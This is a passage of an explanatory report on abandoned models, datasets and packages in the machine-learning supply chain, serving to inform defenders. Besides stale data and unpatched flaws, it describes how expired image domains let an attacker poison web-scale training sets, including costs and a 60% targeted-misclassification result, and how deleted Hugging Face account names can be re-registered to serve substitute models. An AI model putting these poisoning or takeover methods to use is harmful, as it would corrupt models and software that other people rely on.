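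These figures count chains, and a merged model can sit at the end of several. They also cover only the models whose owners declared a base model, which were 117,245 of 760,460 (15.4%). The records were still poor in March 2026, when *TensorDex* (2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories and found information about the model's family in only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, more than half had none. A departing owner would therefore be unable to find and warn most of the people who had built on a model.

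*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash et al., 2024) traced 52,227 language models to only 299 base models. These are closer to families than to single repositories, because the researchers mostly took them from a settings field that gives a general type such as "llama". Losing one repository would rarely cut off a whole family, but it can cut off the users of one version, and some versions have thousands of models built on them.

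The effect of losing a base model depends on what the derived model's owner uploaded. A fully fine-tuned checkpoint contains all its weights, so it still runs. An adapter contains only a small set of changes to the base model's weights, so a program that loads one must also fetch the base model. It usually does this by the model's name on the hub, and fails if nothing is available under that name. Horwitz and colleagues found that most models for generating images, text and other material are now adapters, while classification models are almost always complete. Image generators are therefore among the models most exposed to a missing base.

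When a base model's page is removed, even a complete checkpoint derived from it can lose important documentation, because that page may be the only place that states the base model's licence, training data and known faults. A base model's download count can understate how many people are affected, since many may use only the models derived from it. Horwitz and colleagues found that, for half of the models that had others built on them, the derived models together had more downloads than the model itself.

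Downstream software projects rarely drop a model once they use it. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) tracked 323 open-source GitHub projects through 4,988 releases. It recorded 1,426 changes to the trained models that the projects used: 1,263 additions, 119 removals and 44 replacements. Only 8% of the release histories included the removal of a model, while 35% included the removal of a software library.

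Developers gave a reason for 328 of the changes, and only 12 of those reasons concerned a retired model or function. That could mean that few of the models had disappeared, or that few developers checked. Only 17% of removals had any written explanation or mention. About a third of the explained changes involved testing, often by adding a small model to check that the program worked. In such projects, a missing checkpoint may break the tests before it affects the program's users.

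### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

The best-documented disappearance is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model that the company Runway hosted on Hugging Face. In July 2024, Stalnaker and colleagues found that it had 10,987 likes, the most of any model on the hub, and about 3.8 million recent downloads. It was also the third most common base model, with 2,438 other models listed as built on it.

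Runway deleted its Stable Diffusion model on 29 August 2024. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the model had been trained on LAION, a huge index of images on the web. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index included links to child sexual abuse images. LAION withdrew the index and later released a cleaned version. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the models that could still produce such images. Another researcher, David Evan Harris, asked Runway why the model was still available, and Runway removed it days later.

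Runway gave a different explanation, calling the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained". Both accounts may be true, since a company has little reason to defend a model it no longer works on. By Runway's description, the most-liked model on the hub was already not being actively maintained before its removal, while users continued to download it millions of times. Visitors to the page could hardly have known this. One small sign was a proposed change titled *Delete*, which a user submitted in October 2023 and which was still unanswered when the page had 11,100 likes. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the proposal looks like a mistake that a busy owner might ignore.

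The hub might also have removed the model earlier. In *Report : Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's page, Hugging Face marked the repository as subject to a possible rights dispute between Runway and Stability AI and said it might disable the repository. A checkpoint may therefore go offline even if its owner is active.

After the deletion, people who used the old name got a 404 error. One user, aki0327, who wanted the model for a training program, mistook the error for a problem with the licence agreement and asked for a reset of their licence status. Someone replied that the repository no longer existed and suggested a copy. Another user, muhammad-mujtaba-ai, posted a warning on a different model's page that the original was gone and people should use something else. Neither the hub nor Runway had posted such a notice where these users would see it.

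The old name also stayed in the records of other models. In 2025, Horwitz and colleagues counted 3,038 broken references to Runway's repository, 600 more than the 2,438 declarations of July 2024, and had to add the missing model back to their map by hand. The two studies counted differently, so we can't tell how many people named the repository as their base after it was gone. Models with a complete set of weights would still run despite the broken reference, so 3,038 is not the number of broken models.

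Most users could carry on because others had kept the files. The main replacement is the Hugging Face account stable-diffusion-v1-5, whose page describes its contents as "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". At one point the page showed 2.36 million downloads for the copy, so much of the original's use had apparently moved there. It listed one team member, and the last update was on 7 September 2024, nine days after the deletion. Individual users uploaded further copies. *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes one as a mirror of the deprecated original, and *Stable Diffusion v1.5* describes another as an archival re-upload.

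These copies saved a lot of work, but they also left the model almost as available as before, which defeats the purpose of withdrawing it for safety. Users also have to trust the uploader unless they recorded the hashes of Runway's files and can check that a copy is identical.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in 2025, when the model-sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment companies, banned models made to imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised to save the models and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai had said it would give the original uploaders a short time before it removed the models, but other people made many of the copies. Such a copy can be an orphan as soon as it is uploaded, because the account holder didn't train the model and may know nothing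 about how it was made.

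## Stale datasets and dead data links

Authors abandon datasets as well as packages and checkpoints. The effects are harder to notice, because training on bad data normally finishes without an error message. A dataset can be stale in three separate ways:

- Its content no longer matches the world, or it has known errors that nobody corrects.
- Its authors have withdrawn it, but other people still copy and use it.
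- It is only a list of web links, and the pictures or pages behind them disappear or change owner.

These conditions can overlap. LAION-5B, LAION's withdrawn image index, is a list of links and contains an estimated 700 million duplicates, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

### Errors that nobody corrects

A dataset describes the world as it was when the dataset was collected. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of WordNet, a database of English words from the 1980s. It includes "washwoman" and "chimneysweep" but not "smartphone", so a language model trained on it can do badly on questions about modern life.

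Errors also spread to other datasets. The image collections ImageNet and Tiny Images took their categories from WordNet, including offensive names for people. ImageNet's owners removed more than 600,000 images in 2019, and Tiny Images' creators withdrew the whole dataset in 2020. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which were built from Tiny Images, remained in use. Luccioni and colleagues found that nobody systematically rechecks derived datasets when the original turns out to be faulty.

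If 3% of the answers in a test set are wrong, a model that gets everything right scores 97%, and a model that learned the same mistakes from similar data can beat it. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes that Labeled Faces in the Wild, a 2007 test of whether two photos show the same person, has mislabelled images. In 2019 the dataset gained a disclaimer against using it to conclude that a system is suitable for commercial purposes. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) still found four commercial systems that advertised their results on it.

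A test set can also go stale when later training sets include the same material. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) checked how many of the people in MS1MV3, a face dataset, also appear in the training set WebFace42M, and flagged 82,780 of about 93,400 (89%). Training on WebFace42M therefore exposes a model to most of the people in the test, which makes its accuracy look better than it would be on people outside its training data.

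Some datasets have no known author who could correct them. In May 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reported on published research that used medical data of unclear origin. One paper acknowledged that it had no information about the data's source but still made clinical recommendations. Scientific Reports retracted three of the papers. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) points out that abandoned benchmarks have no developers left to tell users to stop using them, and proposes that government agencies or industry groups do so instead.

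### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Owners who withdraw a dataset can delete their own copy but not anyone else's. Peng and colleagues followed two prominent cases: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, which had about 10 million pictures of 100,000 people, and Duke University's DukeMTMC, which was for tracking people across several cameras. Both owners took their datasets down in April 2019, after an investigation criticised how they had collected the images and how others were using them.

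The researchers read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or its derivatives. In this sample, papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. Scaled up to all the citing papers, that is roughly 270 and 370 uses. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could not find every derivative.

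Most of this use was through derived datasets, which people make by cropping or relabelling the pictures and publishing the result under a new name. These copies stay online after the original is taken down. Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, counted 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives, at least 116 of which used derived datasets.

A model's weights still reflect its training data after the dataset is deleted. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the repositories released their models under commercial licences. A company that downloads one of these models is using a system trained on withdrawn pictures, and may never have heard of the dataset.

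The owners also gave users little reason to stop using the datasets. Luccioni and colleagues compared six datasets that their creators had withdrawn or cut down. Three came with some public notice, while the other three disappeared from their websites without any. Only Tiny Images' creators asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. The page for MegaFace, another face dataset, said that its goals had been met and that maintaining it would be an administrative burden. This explanation appeared shortly after a newspaper investigation suggested that the dataset might violate a privacy law. Microsoft told a journalist that its "research challenge is over" but put no explanation on the page for MS-Celeb-1M. Less than two months after the withdrawal, someone had uploaded that dataset to a file-sharing site for researchers.

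Nobody seems to have repeated the count of papers since 2021, but the practice continues. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that most of the best-known datasets of real faces are gone from their original sources, and that people frequently redistribute them. In October 2026, *How Private is Private?* presented a benchmark for methods that hide a person's identity in a photo. The benchmark uses MegaFace and MS1MV2, a descendant of MS-Celeb-1M. The paper states where the pictures came from and says that the licences of its sources permit research use and derivative processing. Peng and colleagues had noted that the original MS-Celeb-1M licence banned distributing the dataset or derivatives. That licence went offline with the dataset, so later users can't easily check what they are allowed to do.

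Withdrawing a dataset has had more effect where journals acted on the withdrawal. Kaggle, a site for sharing data and competing to build models, took down a collection of face pictures that researchers had used to train systems for detecting autism. For Better Science's *burt this bloke wont kaggle* (2026), a critical blog post, lists two papers that used versions of the collection and that PLOS One retracted in December 2025. Kaggle had also removed a stroke dataset by July 2026, after a dental journal complained about copyright. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that journals have retracted several papers that used Kaggle's problematic datasets, but that other journals have published more such papers. Users also can't judge the quality of a dataset from its removal for copyright.

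People can switch from a flawed dataset to a corrected replacement if one exists. LAION's revised index, Re-LAION-5B, left out 2,236 links that matched records of known illegal material. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built a new image dataset partly from LAION, keeping only LAION images that were also in the "safe" edition of the revised index. This removed 1.29 million images, so the safe edition evidently excludes much more than the 2,236 links.

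### Links that stop working

Curators of link-based image datasets commonly start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) describes how they extract each image's address and the text the page supplies for it. They then download and filter the images, but publish only the addresses and text. This avoids redistributing copyrighted images and saves space, since the images in LAION-5B would take up several hundred terabytes. But someone who follows a link later may get the original image, a different image under the old caption, or nothing.

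Five download attempts give a rough idea of how much data has been lost. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) rechecked CC3M, a 2018 set of captioned images. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports figures for part of the image collection DataComp and for OBELICS, a collection of web documents with text and images. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) downloaded a larger part of DataComp. *RefinedGAW* (Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues, 2026) tested a sample of links to pages and PDFs on German university websites.

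| Dataset | Links or documents | Date of test | Still downloadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3.3 million images | 2023 | 88% |
| DataComp-Medium | 128 million images | 2025 or earlier | 78% |
| OBELICS | 141 million documents | June 2024 | 50% |
| DataComp | 371.8 million images tried | April 2026 | 76% |
| RefinedGAW, web pages | sample of 10,000 | August 2026 | 36% |
| RefinedGAW, PDFs | sample of 10,000 | August 2026 | 40% |

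There doesn't seem to be a comparable figure for LAION from 2025 or 2026. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says only that a large portion of LAION's images has become unavailable. DataComp is the closest substitute, because it also draws on Common Crawl and overlaps heavily with LAION.

The figure for OBELICS is low partly because the researchers discarded any document that was missing even one image. If each image has an 80% chance of surviving, a document with three images has a 51% chance of keeping all of them.

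Age explains much of the loss in RefinedGAW, whose links date from 2012 to 2025. Only 19% of the web pages from February 2013 could still be downloaded, compared with 75% of those from June 2025, the newest links, which were about fourteen months old. Some of the pages that failed to download may still exist, because the download tool skipped any that a site's current rules closed to automated visitors.

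Refusals also complicate the DataComp figure. Of all the links Oh and colleagues tried, 6.4% returned "not found", 2.9% had a site name that no longer worked, and 6.5% returned error 403, which means the server refused the request. A refused link is often still live, but the person building the dataset misses the image either way. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) opened a sample of problem links in a real browser and found that 99.7% of those with error 403 were not dead. That test covered links to cited sources rather than training images, but many image sites probably block bulk downloads in the same way.

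Counting only the links that return errors can also understate the losses, because a server may report success and then deliver an error message or an advertisement. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) found that 11.8% of a set of cited links were dead by their status codes, but 16.0% no longer served the right content when such pages were included. In image datasets, these pages can end up in the training data. *Theia* (2026), which rebuilt part of Incidents1M, another dataset of image links, had to guard against error pages saved as images.

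Because of these losses, two teams that train on the "same" dataset a year apart use different data, and a difference between their models' scores may come from the data rather than their methods. The missing images are also not quite random. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared DataComp images that failed to download with those that succeeded. On average, the lost images were larger, contained more faces and matched their captions better, although the differences were slight.

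Publishing the images themselves solves the problem, as Aubin and colleagues did with the 103.8 million pictures in MONET. Idahl and colleagues released only links because European law is unclear about redistributing such collections. Links also let website owners keep a picture out of later downloads by deleting it, which they can't do once a copy has been published.

### Expired domains behind training data

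A website's domain registration expires unless the owner renews it. Anyone can then register the name and control what every old link to it returns. If a published dataset pairs captions with links to images on that domain, the new owner can replace the images but not the captions. Package maintainers face a related risk when the domain of their email address expires.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much training data was exposed in this way. In May and August 2022, they looked up every domain in ten datasets, each time from two locations, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Expired domains held 0.29% of the images in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. The share was 0.71% for LAION-400M, 1.04% for CC3M and 6.48% for PubFig, a face dataset from 2010. Older datasets generally had a larger share, but COYO-700M had 1.51% even though it came out in August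 2022. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains had expired before its release.

The researchers calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, which is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M. They bought a few of the domains, returned only "not found" errors, and recorded who requested images. During that time, more than 800 downloads of the datasets reached these domains, so people were still fetching the data years after its release.

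Altering a very small share of a dataset's images can affect a model trained on it. Researchers simulated this by changing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M. Models trained on the altered copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of trials.

They found no sign that anyone had actually done this. In CC3M, only one domain with more than ten images had changed owners and begun serving different images, and its new owner was showing advertisements. A check of LAION-400M also found nothing malicious. These checks covered two datasets and ended in 2022 or 2023, so they provide little evidence about the years since.

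The exposed share has probably grown. In the April 2026 download of DataComp, 2.9% of the links failed because the domain name did not resolve, a higher share than Carlini and colleagues found in any of the large web datasets they tested. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since a busy download can record a temporary failure as a missing domain. Some expired domains are also not for sale.

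### What a stored hash accepts and rejects

Dataset curators responded mainly by publishing hashes, the same kind of fingerprint that lockfiles store. The curator records a hash beside each link, and the user's program discards any file whose hash differs. With a secure method such as SHA-256, nobody can practically make a different image with the same hash, so a new owner of the domain can no longer substitute one undetected.

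After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets added SHA-256 hashes of the images: CC3M, its larger successor CC12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains, but it protects users only if they turn it on. PubFig and FaceScrub, another face dataset, already had hashes, but most of the popular programs for downloading them didn't check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, including OBELICS, had no hashes.

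A hash check also rejects harmless edits. If a website shrinks a photo to load faster or saves it in a newer format, the photo looks the same to a person, but its hash changes. In CC3M, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had their original hash. Strict checking would discard 62% of the images still online and leave a third of the original dataset. Most of the rejected files are probably harmless, because the researchers found little tampering when they looked for it.

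Perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of these images. COYO-700M includes them. But an attacker can design a harmful picture that matches a perceptual hash and so passes the check.

What the hash covers also matters. Idahl and colleagues stored hashes of the text they had extracted from each document. In their 2026 test, 23% of the PDFs were still available and byte-for-byte identical to the archived files. When the researchers extracted the text from these PDFs again, only 36% gave exactly the same text, because the extraction model doesn't always produce the same output. Checking the text hashes would therefore have rejected most of the unchanged files.

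A hash also can't show that an image was correct when it was hashed. If a curator adds hashes years after collecting the links, any image that changed in between gets a valid hash for its new content. Carlini and colleagues supplied hashes only for datasets where they had the original data or something close to it.

### The end of dataset loading scripts

A dataset can also become unusable even when its files are intact and its links still work. Many datasets on Hugging Face came with a loading script, a Python program that downloaded the data and arranged it into rows. Running a stranger's script has the same risk as running the custom code in a model repository. According to a forum reply in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, Hugging Face at one point turned off its online preview for such datasets because some people were abusing it.

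In 2025, version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's datasets library stopped supporting these scripts. Datasets that still depended on one failed to load, even if their repositories had not changed. In July 2025, a user following a Hugging Face tutorial found that its example dataset, superb, no longer loaded, according to a copy of the library's issue list on Hugging Face. In the forum thread *raw_datasets = load_dataset(“conll2003”)*, a user reported the same failure for CoNLL-2003, a well-known language dataset. The person who answered suggested using a copy under another account.

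Users can also install an older version of the library, as someone advises in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, but they then miss later fixes. The lasting repair is to convert the data to a standard format that needs no script. Anyone can convert the data and propose the change, but only someone with write access to the repository can accept it. In September 2025, a user reported that BIGPATENT, a dataset in Northeastern University's account, would not load. By the next day, according to another copied issue on Hugging Face, someone had proposed an update and hoped it would be "merged soon".

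If the owner of such a dataset has left, the proposal can go unanswered indefinitely, and no current version of the library can load the dataset in the meantime. There doesn't seem to be a public count of these datasets. The reports cover individual, mostly well-known datasets, whose users are the most likely to complain and to find a working copy. An obscure dataset with an absent owner could have stopped loading in 2025 without anyone reporting it.

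## Flaws that nobody fixes and upgrades that an abandoned package blocks

Someone who finds a security flaw in a package usually tells its maintainers privately and gives them time to release a fix before publishing the details. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on the AI company's search for flaws in widely used software, the usual limit is 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one is ready sooner. If the package is abandoned, nobody replies and the 90 days pass without a patch.

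The finder then has to decide whether to publish anyway. If the finder publishes, users can stop using the package, but attackers also learn about the flaw. Keeping quiet protects users only until someone else finds the same flaw.

### Advisories with no fixed version

A published flaw normally gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue, and an advisory that lists the affected versions and the first fixed one. Update tools check whether a program uses an affected version and, if so, propose an upgrade to the fixed one. If no fixed version exists, they can only warn the developer.

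In the May 2026 survey, 110 advisories list no fixed version, and some of these were for packages abandoned long before anyone filed the advisory. The survey gives no count of such cases, so the 110 may also include advisories for maintained packages whose developers dispute the flaw or are still working on a fix.

TorchServe, PyTorch's archived model server, is a machine learning package in this position. PyTorch's *Security Policy* still lists version 0.11.1 as supported, below the notice that no security patches are planned. In July 2026, almost a year after the project was archived, the vulnerability database OSV published *PYSEC-2026-1973* (2026), an advisory for a flaw in the latest version. One of TorchServe's scripts refers to an online storage area without checking who owns it. OSV rates the flaw as medium severity, and people who only run the server probably never use that script.

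### Fixes that nobody can release

Sometimes an outsider, often the person who reported the flaw, writes a fix. Someone with write access to the source repository then has to merge it, and someone has to publish a new release on the registry. Merging and publishing require separate permissions, often on separate sites, so a project can have people who can merge a patch but nobody who can publish it.

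In the survey, 1,414 dead or dormant packages have only one publishing account, and losing that account would block every future release of the package. The survey doesn't show how many of those accounts are already out of use. Some owners still log in, but others may have changed jobs or lost the device they need to sign in.

If the registry account is gone, the fix stays in the source repository and the registry keeps serving the flawed version. A developer who knows about the fix can install the package from the repository, but everyone else who uses the package has to find out and do the same. Developers whose packages depend on it can't easily do this for their own users, because PyPI rejects packages that list a repository address as a dependency. The registry can transfer the name to a new owner, but that takes weeks and requires a volunteer who wants to run the project, not just release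 one fix.

Linux distributions handle flaws in abandoned packages better than PyPI and npm do. Unlike those registries, they have packagers who keep their own copies of programs and can patch them without waiting for the original developers.

### Thirty-three flaws in cJSON

cJSON, a small library that C programs use to read a common data format, has had all of these problems at once. In July 2026, Coopersmith (2026), in *33 Vulnerabilities in cJSON*, passed on a security researcher's findings to a public mailing list. The researcher had found 33 flaws with a mix of AI and manual work, and all of them were still in the current code. Other people had already reported several of them, in some cases years earlier. Some of those reports had no reply, and a few had a working patch attached that nobody had merged. The researcher therefore published the findings instead of filing another report.

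The 33 flaws vary in seriousness. The first thirteen involve unsafe memory use or can make a program stop responding, and most of the rest lose data or change the wrong item. A few cause a crash only when the tester compiles the library with particular diagnostic tools. The researcher warned users against simply applying the unmerged patches, because some introduce new bugs.

Other fixes had reached cJSON's repository but not an official release, so people who installed version 1.7.19 did not get them. In June, Zeckma (2026) collected these fixes into a patch for Linux From Scratch, a project that teaches people to build their own Linux system. Distributions can't help much with flaws that have no usable patch. Debian's *Information on source package cjson* lists thirteen older flaws as resolved, but six from 2026 as open in all four Debian releases it covers.

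cJSON would not have counted as dead in the May 2026 survey. The files in version 1.7.19 date from September 2025, and one release in the past year was enough to make a repository active. A project can therefore pass a reasonable test of maintenance and still leave security reports unanswered for years.

### How an abandoned package blocks someone else's fix

An abandoned package can also keep its users on a flawed version of another, well-maintained package. Suppose a recipe program uses package A to read recipe files. A needs package B, and A's last release, 1.4, accepts only versions of B from 1.2 to below 2. A's owner then disappears. Years later, B's developers discover a flaw in every existing version of B and fix it in 2.0.1, which A does not accept.

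When someone installs the recipe program, the resolver picks A 1.4 and then the newest B that A accepts, which is 1.9.3. The program works, and the developer may never have heard of B. If a security tool raises a warning, the developer can add a requirement for B 2.0.1 or later. The resolver can't combine that with A 1.4, so it tries A's older releases. If they all have the same limit, the installation fails. If an early release had no upper limit, the resolver may choose it, leaving the developer with the fixed B but a version of A that lacks years of bug fixes.

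With npm, the installation would succeed because npm can install two versions of the same package side by side. The recipe program's own code would use B 2.0.1, while A would still use 1.9.3. The developer might believe the problem was solved.

A's owner had a good reason to set the limit, because a new major version usually breaks some existing code and nobody could test A against a version of B that didn't exist yet. Maintained packages often set such limits too. Transformers limits tokenizers in the same way, but Hugging Face can raise that limit in its next release, while an abandoned package's limit is permanent.

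The ways out differ mainly in who has to do the work and how many people benefit from it.

| Way out | Who has to act | Who gets the fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the fix for B 1.x as well, as version 1.9.4 | B's developers | Everyone who uses A, at their next update | Extra work on an old series |
| Tell the installer to ignore A's limit | Each program's developer | That program | A may fail with B 2 |
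| Copy A and change the limit | Anyone | Those who switch to the copy | Somebody has to maintain the copy |
| Replace A or do without it | Each program's developer | That program | Rewriting and testing |
| Keep B 1.9.3 and avoid the flawed function | Each program's developer | Nobody, but the program may be safe | A new check after every change |

Releasing B 1.9.4 would help the most people, since it fits A's limit and nobody would have to edit anything. But B's developers may have stopped supporting the old series, and they have no duty to the users of someone else's abandoned package.

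Ignoring the limit is the quickest option for one developer. It works if A uses only parts of B that did not change in version 2. If B's developers have renamed a function that A calls, the program may crash, perhaps only when a user opens an unusual recipe. The developer therefore has to test A, whose code they may never have read. An override also normally applies only to the program where the developer set it, so if others install the recipe program as a package, they still get B 1.9.3.

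Many developers will get A through another package, C. C's maintainers can solve the problem for all of C's users by releasing a version that doesn't depend on A. If C is also abandoned, each user has to work around two abandoned packages.

There seems to be no count of the known flaws that remain in use for this reason. The 110 advisories don't include these cases, because B's advisory lists a fixed version.

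### Outdated components in hosted AI apps

An app can also stay on a flawed version because nobody upgrades it, even when nothing blocks the upgrade. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study accepted for the security conference CCS 2026, collected 972,546 public apps from Hugging Face, ModelScope and Replicate between September 2024 and December 2025. These apps let people use a model through a web page, without installing anything.

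Many of the apps use Gradio, a Python library for building such web pages. The researchers checked each app's Gradio version against the versions affected by five known flaws that can let an attacker run code on the app's server. They found 139,475 apps (14.3%) with at least one of the flaws and 113,286 with more than one. An attacker who takes control of such an app could read what other people type into it or steal the passwords and access tokens its developer stored there.

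The 14.3% is a share of all apps, including the many that don't use Gradio. Apps built with Gradio or Streamlit, a similar library, made up 48.6% of apps on Hugging Face and 69.1% of apps on ModelScope, or about 462,000 in total. The affected apps are 30% of that group, so they must be at least 30% of Gradio apps.

Gu and colleagues point out that they counted versions, not apps that an attacker could break into. Some apps may never use the flawed part of Gradio. The study also doesn't measure abandonment. Gradio has maintainers, and all five flaws became public in 2023 or 2024, so app owners had at least a year to update. Some owners have probably forgotten a demo they built for a class or a paper. Others may still maintain their app but keep an old version of Gradio because a newer one broke something.

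Copying makes the problem worse. Hugging Face lets users duplicate an app with one click, and the researchers found 23,533 duplicates. A copy normally starts with the same Gradio version as the original, and updating the original doesn't change the copy.

### Flagged models that stay in use

Models can also carry known security problems for years. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) covers 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026, mostly because of files that could run code while loading, such as pickle files. The researchers searched public GitHub code for the models' names and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories.

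The most common name belonged to a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated tests, which appeared in 350 repositories. The second most common is a better example of real use: a model that labels text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and 449 repositories refer to it.

A model's name in a file doesn't prove that a program loads the model, so Nguyen and colleagues also examined how Python programs, excluding test files, loaded 289 of the models. In 553 of 554 relevant places, the way the program loaded the model matched the reported problem. In about half of them, the loading function had no safeguard against code in the model file. In most of the others, the developer had left out or turned off an available safeguard. Some of those omissions may be harmless, because PyTorch has blocked most code in pickle files by default since version 2.6, released in January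 2025, but projects that use older versions don't have that protection.

This study doesn't measure abandonment either, because it didn't check whether the owners of the flagged models still respond or whether anyone maintains the 5,040 repositories. A model can also stay flagged because its owner disagrees with the warning.

The findings suggest that a flagged model may go unrepaired if its owner is gone. The usual repair is to save the weights in the safetensors format and remove the pickle file, but as with datasets that need converting, only someone with write access can accept the change. Repairing the original also doesn't fix models that other people have already built on it. The popular text-labelling model had 24 such descendants, and only four of them used safetensors, so each of the other 20 needs an active owner to convert it.

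### AI searches of code that nobody maintains

An abandoned package may have no known flaws only because nobody has examined it. AI has made examining packages cheap, and in 2026 companies began scanning thousands of projects at a time.

One of the largest scans came from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports 14,090 confirmed flaws in 3,915 open-source projects after two months. The system built a working demonstration of each flaw and reran it in a clean environment. Only 85 of the flaws were in public records, and most of those had become public two to eight weeks after Unit 42 found them, which suggests that other people were searching the same code.

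Most of the projects had fewer than 10,000 lines of code. The 2,197 JavaScript and TypeScript projects averaged 1.3 flaws each, so being small does not make a package safe. The scan is much weaker evidence about machine learning packages, since Python shared a group of only 12 projects with Ruby and several other languages. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against flaws that have no patch yet, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as urgent. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the projects were abandoned.

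Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports (71%) and patched 629 of the flaws (12%). In late May, it had reported 1,596 flaws, of which 97 (6%) were patched. By November, the patched share had doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled to almost 4,500.

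The 1,452 reports without an acknowledgement are not a count of abandoned projects, because Anthropic was still sending reports at the end of October and some maintainers had had only a few days to reply. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, so some of those may be wrong. The patched share may slightly overstate how many flaws are fixed for users, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts a flaw as patched once a patch has "landed", which in a project like cJSON can be long before a release.

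Many of the named projects, such as Wireshark and LibreOffice, are well known and clearly maintained, but even their maintainers struggle with the volume of reports. Anthropic wrote in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Volunteers were also receiving many poor reports that other people had generated with AI. A dormant project with one remaining maintainer is in a worse position, because a few dozen reports could take up all of that person's available time or lead them to quit.

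Unit 42's AI system also drafts a patch for each flaw it finds, which could save days of work for a maintainer who trusts the draft. But for an abandoned package, writing the patch was often not the main obstacle. cJSON already had patches that nobody merged, and an AI system, like any other outsider, isn't authorized to publish a release.

In June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) and a group of large companies announced Akrites, a joint effort to fix flaws in critical open-source software. Akrites is to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer. The announcement doesn't explain how Akrites would obtain the right to publish under an absent owner's name. It also promises fixes only for the latest version, which would not help people who must stay on an older version because another abandoned package requires it.

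### Quick fixes in maintained software

AI searches for flaws can lead to quick repairs when the people who receive the findings can also release a fix. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing one of Anthropic's models. That was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in version 148 with an earlier model.

Users of Anthropic's security tool for companies also patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of its launch. Anthropic attributed this speed largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic didn't say how many flaws those companies had found or how serious they were.

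The researcher who published the cJSON flaws had no fixed version to offer and could only advise people who use the library on untrusted data to consider replacing it.

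## How abandoned names and accounts are taken over

A package can become dangerous after its owner leaves even if its code has no flaws. Programs find packages and checkpoints by name, so whoever controls a name decides what those programs receive. Someone else can gain that control by registering the name of a deleted account on a model hub, registering the name of a deleted package, buying the expired domain of a maintainer's e-mail address, or persuading a tired maintainer to hand over a project. The evidence for the first method comes from researchers' demonstrations. The other three have all led to malicious code in packages that people were using.

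### Deleted accounts on Hugging Face

Deleting a model from Hugging Face leaves the owner's account in place, so nobody else can publish under the old name. But an owner who deletes the account also gives up its name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), from Unit 42, reported that anyone could then register the name and create a model with the same title as the old one, which every program still requesting the old one would download.

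Suppose a cookery school publishes a model that writes recipes, and hundreds of programs load it. The school closes and deletes its account. Anyone who runs one of the programs gets a 404 error, unless they have a local copy of the model. Most developers would notice and switch to another model. But some programs run only once a year, and some are examples that nobody has tried lately. If a stranger registers the school's name, the error goes away and these programs load the stranger's model.

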